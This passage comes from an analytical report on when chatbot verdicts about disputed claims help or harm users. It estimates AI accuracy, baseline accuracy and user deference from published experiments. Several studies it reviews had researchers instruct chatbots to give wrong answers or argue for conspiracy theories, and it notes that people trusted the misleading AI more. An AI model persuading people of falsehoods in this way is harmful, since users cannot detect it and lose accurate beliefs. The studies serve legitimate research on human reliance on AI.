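Comparing a chatbot's score on all political claims with the public's score on the most divisive ones would exaggerate the benefit of a verdict. Selecting divisive questions lowers u, but it probably lowers a too, because people often disagree when the available sources disagree, and this makes the questions harder for a chatbot as well. So although an accuracy of 0.6 is enough to beat a u of 0.52, it doesn't follow that chatbots should always give verdicts on divided questions.

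The people who ask are also a self-selected group. Someone who is certain about the county's ballots has little reason to check, so those who ask may be more doubtful than the general public, and more often wrong at the time they ask. It is harder to guess what they would believe after checking other sources.

### What withholding leaves in place

The headline experiments record people's immediate judgments, whereas u also reflects what people learn elsewhere after the chatbot withholds its verdict. For most disputed questions, they do this by using a search engine.

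The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which found almost no difference between chatbots and search engines, gives some idea of how much searching helps. Each participant researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. The other two served as a control, to show how much answers would change without research. The 584 people in the chatbot group and 563 in the search group rated 16 statements, half of them true, on a seven-point scale.

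Beliefs changed only slightly in either group. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search engine users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10. In the researchers' statistical model, which uses a different scale, doing research had an effect of 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32).

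The trial was too imprecise to show that the two methods are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 either way as negligible, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. A chatbot could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than a search engine to about half again as effective. In follow-up trials with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade users made no detectable difference either.

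Participants spent an average of 20 minutes searching on their two topics, or 18 with a chatbot, which is probably far longer than most users would spend checking a post. Good information on these topics is also plentiful.

Searching online can mislead people when reliable pages are scarce. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which they encouraged some people to search online before judging recent news articles. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles, an effect concentrated among those whose search engines returned low-quality results. It also raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources, but had an inconsistent effect on belief in true articles from mainstream sources.

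The two sets of results are compatible. There are years of official reports about immigration, while a false story published yesterday may appear only on the sites that invented it and a few that copied it. Someone who searches for its exact wording will find those sites first. The same scarcity of good sources lowers a chatbot's accuracy, so a and u probably both fall on new rumours, and we can't tell whether the gap between them has grown by measuring only one.

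NPR's test compared chatbots and search engines on the same questions. In 18 of 120 cases, or 15%, the relevant links on the first page of search results offered only false information. The chatbots failed to challenge the false story in under 7% of their replies. This suggests that a was above u for these questions, but the test didn't measure what people would believe after using the search results. A search page passed if just one relevant link avoided repeating the story uncritically, and a reader might well click on a different one. The chatbots' lead might therefore be larger than the gap between these percentages, or smaller if readers are good at choosing links.

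#### After a refusal

There is very little direct evidence about what people do when a chatbot declines to answer, and refusals have become too rare to study easily in normal use. The EBU counted 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round. In NewsGuard's audits, the refusal rate had fallen to zero by August 2025. NewsGuard says earlier refusals "left users in the dark", according to The Decoder, but its audits tested chatbots, not their users.

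The closest evidence is an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about 15 headlines. It often replied that something was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened. Belief in the two false headlines rose by 9.1 points (95% interval 1.7 to 16.4), and willingness to share them rose by 9.8 points. Belief in the 13 true headlines did not change significantly.

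So a reply without a verdict can change what people believe. Readers may have taken "It is possible" as mild support for the headline. If half the claims on a list were false and each false claim got the same 9-point boost, withholding a verdict in these words would lower u by about 4.5 points. Two headlines are far too few to support such a general estimate, and a flat refusal or a list of opposing views might have a different effect. The experiment also recorded only people's immediate beliefs.

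A better experiment would take people who really want to know the answer, randomly give them a verdict, a list of views or a refusal, and ask them again a day later. The second and third groups' answers would directly measure u for each way of withholding.

### Settled questions and open ones

Many questions that divide the public don't divide specialists. BMJ (2026) describes a study that graded chatbots' health answers partly on whether they struck a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. The evidence suggests that *a* is fairly high on settled questions, because reliable sources are plentiful and mostly agree. The 93% rejection rate for stories that fact-checkers had addressed is probably the best available guide to *a* here, although it covers only false stories.

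Nobody can measure an AI system's accuracy, a, on questions that still divide specialists, because the correct answers aren't known. Results from exams such as HLE don't solve this problem, since their questions are hard but have known answers. A chatbot that has learned from a divided literature will probably side with the larger camp. If it does, its accuracy is about the same as that camp's chance of being right, which might be 60% or 70% on a question where most experts lean one way, and could be below 50% in a field where a mistaken view is popular.

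Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a model whose training data stops at a known date, turning off its web search and asking it about disputed questions that specialists have since settled. They would need polls from the same period to find the matching value of u.

The ranges in the table are judgements that fit the measurements, not statistical intervals. A mixed reply counts as closer to wrong than right, and the ranges apply to sincere questions put to one of the more widely used chatbots. For political claims and viral posts, the range for *a* runs from slightly below the Grok estimate to slightly above the stricter score in NPR's test. For new rumours, the upper end of *a* is close to the 76% figure for stories that no fact-checker had addressed. Most values of *u* are based on the 71% implied by the headline experiments and are lower where reliable sources are scarce.

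| Type of question | AI accuracy (a) | Baseline accuracy (u) | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled among experts but disputed by the public | 0.85–0.95 | 0.60–0.75 | u, because few headline tests let people search first |
| Political claims and viral posts, some already checked | 0.65–0.80 | 0.55–0.70 | u, for the same reason |
| Details of the day's news from established outlets | 0.80–0.90 | 0.50–0.80 | u, because nobody gave the public the same questions |
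| New rumours with few reliable sources | 0.60–0.80 | 0.45–0.65 | Both, because the tests of a used only false claims and the search experiments give mainly the direction of the effect on u |
| Questions chosen because the public is evenly split | 0.55–0.80 | 0.45–0.55 | a, because no test selected questions this way |
| Questions still open among experts | 0.50–0.70 | 0.40–0.60 | Both are guesses |

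## How far people defer, and whether they resist wrong answers

For viral posts and new rumours, the likely ranges of *a* and *u* overlap, so accuracy figures alone don't show whether a verdict would help. That may depend on how often users accept correct verdicts (*h*) and wrong ones (*f*). Experiments give very different figures for both. In some, most people keep their own answer when an AI contradicts it, while in others they adopt nearly anything it tells them.

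Part of the disagreement comes from studies that count all agreement with the AI, including agreement by people who already held that answer. To measure h and f, a researcher has to know what people would have answered without the AI, either by asking them first or by comparing them with a group that had no AI.

### People who mostly keep their own answers

The values h = 0.34 and f = 0.20 used earlier come from Berger and colleagues, who reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists assessing skin lesions and laypeople trying to spot deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time overall.

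People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, and people switched to the correct answer in 34% of these. In 13%, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their correct answer in 80%. The gain in accuracy from the advice is therefore:

0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20 ≈ 0.045

People gained about 4.5 correct answers per hundred. If they had always copied the AI, they would have gained 8 (21 minus 13). They switched in about 29% of all conflicts, so d in the simple model would be 0.29.

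The real gain may be closer to 3 points, based on Berger and colleagues' direct estimates of accuracy. Their figures imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. Weighting these by the AI's accuracy gives a gain of 3 points. The two methods' results could differ because four of the ten datasets contain no first answers. For those, the researchers inferred switching by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't, and counted any movement away from the AI's answer as zero.

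#### Poor judgement or reluctance

People could have a low h because they can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, or because they are reluctant to change their answers. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate the two. They measure discrimination as z(h) − z(f) and reluctance as −½[z(h) + z(f)], where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve.

With h at 0.34 and f at 0.20, discrimination is 0.43 and reluctance is 0.63. Discrimination would be 0 for someone who accepted correct and wrong advice equally often, and reluctance would be 0 for someone with no general leaning for or against advice. So people in these experiments were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and were generally reluctant to take any.

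If people lost their reluctance to accept the AI's answers but got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, h would rise to about 0.58 and f to about 0.42. The gain would grow from 4.5 points to 6.9, because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. But people would also accept more than twice as many of its mistakes.

Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how readily they took advice. In these tasks, the average user's accuracy is therefore probably a fair guide to the break-even point.

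#### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues recommend a procedure in which the AI gives no advice. A person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person answers independently and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining answers from people who had worked without AI.

The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled lead was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). This is close to the estimated gain from advice, but the two figures measure different things. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the conflicts where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The 71% is about twice the rate at which people who received the AI's advice switched to it when it was right.

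Putting these two rates into the formula gives an average accuracy gain of about 8 points over people working alone. That is the same gain as copying the AI every time, but people still make the decision. The procedure needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, which a hospital might be able to afford.

A chatbot company could imitate part of this. The chatbot could ask users what they think before showing its verdict and, if the two answers conflict, suggest that they ask somebody else. That person would have to answer without consulting the same chatbot.

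These results may not apply directly to chatbots. In nine of the ten datasets, the AI was a specialised program that displayed a label or a probability. The tenth, from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment on headlines, used ChatGPT. Some of the specialised programs also explained their predictions in separate trials, but the explanations didn't consistently improve discrimination.

### Heavy deference on puzzles

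Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe much heavier deference. They call it "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

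Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. These percentages are rates of agreement, not h and f, but comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot gives estimates of both.

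| Puzzles solved correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points out of a possible 54.2, so h is about 0.46. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points out of a possible 45.8, so f is about 0.31. The implied d is about 0.4.

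The break-even accuracy is only about 0.36, because most people got the puzzles wrong without help. With the two kinds of puzzle weighted equally, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51% and people without it about 46%, so an AI that was wrong half the time still made this group slightly more accurate.

Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Average confidence was 77% with access and 65% without, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who received more wrong answers.

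#### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%.

The paid group's apparent resistance to error seems to come mainly from being much better at solving the puzzles without AI. Calculated from the accuracy figures, f was 0.28 without payment and feedback and 0.29 with them, and h was 0.45 and 0.47, but accuracy without AI, u, rose from 0.42 to 0.64. A chatbot that was right half the time would therefore have raised the unpaid group's accuracy by about 7 points and lowered the paid group's by about 1. These estimates are rough because the baselines rest on a single puzzle per person.

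Someone who rejects a false verdict on a disputed fact hasn't always avoided an error, because they may have rejected it after working out the answer, which they would have done without the chatbot too.

#### People who choose to ask

The averages include people who never opened the chatbot, whereas everyone who asks a chatbot about a disputed fact has chosen to use it. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave looked separately at participants who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles. With no time limit, this group solved 80.0% of the puzzles on which the chatbot would give the right answer and 20.4% of those on which it would give a wrong one. Participants overall solved 46.9% without AI.

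If the regular users would have done equally well alone, h is about 0.62 and f about 0.57. They may have been weaker than average at the puzzles, in which case the true f is lower and the true h higher. Still, people who choose to consult a chatbot probably defer considerably more than the average participant.

Deference also varied from person to person. In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. A survey that measured only average trust would not show these differences.

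### When the AI is wrong and people could say "I don't know"

Unlike the puzzle experiments, the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people would rather give no answer. The 3,132 participants could decline to answer any of six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film.

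The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would be wrong, and it was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded AI replies, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In Study 3, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. These payments match the earlier payoff formula with c at 1, which sets the harm of a false belief equal to the benefit of a true one. The table uses that payoff for all four groups and treats the reported accuracy as a share of all six questions.

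| | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% | −0.12 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% | −0.76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% | −0.05 |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% | −0.60 |

With money at stake, people without the AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and people with it lost about 36 cents. Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have done better than the average person in any of the four groups.

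When no money was at stake, access to the AI lowered the payoff by 0.64. On balance, it moved 17 people in every hundred from right to wrong, which accounts for 0.34 of the fall because each of them lost the gain for being right and also took a penalty for being wrong. It moved another 30 from undecided to wrong, which accounts for the remaining 0.30.

By the same figures, about 94% of the people who would have declined to answer without the AI gave an answer when they had it, while about 61% of those who would have been right lost their correct answer. With money at stake, the figures were 80% and 41%. Undecided people therefore seem to have been one and a half to two times as responsive as everyone else, whereas the basic calculation assumed that they defer equally often. Some of them may have made their own guess rather than copying the AI.

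#### What the film questions cannot measure

The design cannot measure h, because the AI almost never gave a correct answer for people to accept. It also cannot show that access to AI lowers accuracy in general. Newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried, such as GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question.

The results put rough limits on the break-even accuracy for the group with no money at stake, assuming undecided people would accept a correct verdict as readily as a wrong one. If nobody who was wrong would accept a correction, the AI would have to be right 68% of the time for access to improve the payoff, compared with 37% if everybody who was wrong would accept one. The loss in the table is therefore compatible with a large gain from an accurate AI, and the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers would then be part of that gain.

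In Study 2, average confidence without money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it, although those with the AI were much less accurate. Someone that confident in a false claim about ballots is more likely to repeat it than someone who is unsure, who may check again or keep quiet.

### Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

People might accept true claims more readily than false ones because true claims have better evidence behind them, but a fluent explanation can make a false claim look well supported.

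Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge whether each AI-generated answer matched a science article. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People who read an AI-written explanation were quicker than people who had only the full article, but they accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. People who read three relevant passages were also quicker, and their judgements were about as accurate as those of people who had only the full article.

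The researchers told the explaining model to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. They also cite earlier work on checking claims, in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept false claims. A chatbot that quotes the county's official figures beside its verdict might therefore protect users better than one that adds its own persuasive paragraph.

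#### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In the first two experiments of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was on average not clearly better at lowering people's belief in conspiracy theories than at raising it. Across all three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

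| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |

The two average effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. In the first experiment, though, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for one. Smaller shifts were more common among people who heard arguments for a theory. But a small shift is enough to change the answer of someone who starts near 50.

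People rated the AI's arguments more highly, and their trust in AI rose more, when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it, so their opinions of the AI wouldn't have revealed that it was misleading them. A correction afterwards lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to below where it had started. But participants got that correction because the researchers knew that the model had misled them.

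In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to persuade people using only accurate arguments, which greatly reduced its ability to increase belief in conspiracy theories. True claims can therefore have an advantage when the AI has to argue honestly, even if listeners are poor at recognising dishonest arguments.

The first two experiments probably overstate how persuasive a chatbot's ordinary mistakes are. A chatbot that reaches a false verdict by accident has no instruction to defend it, and may hedge or link to a source that contradicts it. But it may also sound just as confident as when it is right, and may give a user who objects several other plausible arguments for the same mistake.

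#### Advisers that are wrong again and again

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser after a few mistakes. Participants first answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to support. In the first four conversations, it supported the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much influence it still had.

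When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the AI's record made no difference. These rates can't be used as h and f, because they compare AIs with different records rather than true and false claims.

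Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Without feedback, they couldn't tell a perfect adviser from one that was always wrong, so they didn't have the knowledge of an adviser's reliability that Good's theorem assumes.

A good record can also make a later mistake more persuasive. In the first experiment, an AI that had been right four times moved people's confidence towards its answer by about 45 points on average, and by about 46 points when that answer was false. The second figure is imprecise because only 24 people heard the false answer from this AI, but it suggests that each mistake may do more damage when it comes from a generally accurate chatbot than from an unreliable one.

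Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth was an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and was no advantage when the AI stated its answer in a single line. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

#### Looking up the answer afterwards

Users can check a verdict by searching the web, but this may not work well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. They may have looked mainly for evidence supporting answers they already expected to be true.

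In another experiment, the researchers showed some participants the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with it. This improved accuracy where the AI's own answer was wrong, but not overall. A chatbot that sets out both sides before giving its verdict might help users resist its mistakes, but it might also help them less when it is right.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. They suggest that participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That would make h higher than f, as in the earlier example of well-informed and poorly informed users. The benefit would disappear on questions where people are confident but wrong.

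### Why the estimates differ

People are probably less willing to change an answer once they have given it. In six of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. In the puzzle and film experiments, they could consult the AI before thinking about the question. The experiments also differed in their tasks and kinds of AI, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from answering first.

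Holding a view beforehand seems to matter more than having written it down. Few people have strong views on the colour of a cartoon turtle, and Costello and colleagues deliberately asked about theories that participants were unsure of. Someone who thinks the other party stole an election has a reason to reject an unwelcome verdict, even if it is well supported. None of these experiments recruited people for their commitment to a disputed political claim, so their estimates of h may be too high for committed users.

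The subject also affects whether people can check an answer for themselves. Once someone explains why the ball costs 5 cents, the reader can add up the prices to confirm the explanation. Being able to check should raise h more than f. With a reply about the county's ballots, a made-up figure looks the same as a real one, so the reader has to trust the quoted figures or look them up.

Format also matters. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than one-line answers. Whether people ask for the advice seems to matter less. In Study 3 of the film experiments, participants without money at stake requested it for 88% of the questions, and about 61% of those who would have been right lost their correct answer. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, about 74% did. Much of that increase could come from the few questions in Study 3 on which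 people hadn't asked for advice.

### The conditions closest to a disputed question

Someone who asks a chatbot about the ballots does so by choice, hasn't written down an answer first, and gets a reply with an explanation. They aren't paid for being right, and they may not learn the true answer for weeks, if ever. The unpaid puzzle experiments match most of these conditions, and the groups without feedback in the study by Jones and colleagues match the last. But puzzles and science questions don't involve party loyalty. Users who have already taken a side may behave more like the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who usually kept their own answer.

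Deference (d) is plausibly between 0.5 and 0.8 for users who are unsure and between 0.2 and 0.4 for users with a firm view, though these ranges are guesses based on experiments on other questions. If the two groups are about equally common, average deference is close to 0.5. The average would be very different for a chatbot whose users were nearly all unsure or nearly all had firm views.

The ratio of h to f varies less across the estimates, ranging from about 1.1 to 1.7 in the table below. If errors are independent, break-even accuracy depends only on this ratio and on u.

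Much of the variation in break-even accuracy comes from how hard the questions were. The last column removes that source of variation by setting u at 0.65 for every study, and break-even accuracy then ranges from 0.52 to 0.63. It would be 0.65 if people accepted true and false verdicts equally often, as the similar average effects in the first two conspiracy experiments suggest they might. It would also move towards 0.65 if the AI and its users tended to make the same mistakes.

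The table includes the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, described earlier. It leaves out the film, conspiracy and repeated-adviser experiments, which don't provide both h and f.

| Study and condition | u | h | f | Break-even accuracy | Break-even if u were 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, prediction only | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
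| Schemmer and colleagues, with highlighted words | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Shaw and Nave, regular users with no time limit | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Shaw and Nave, no payment or feedback | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
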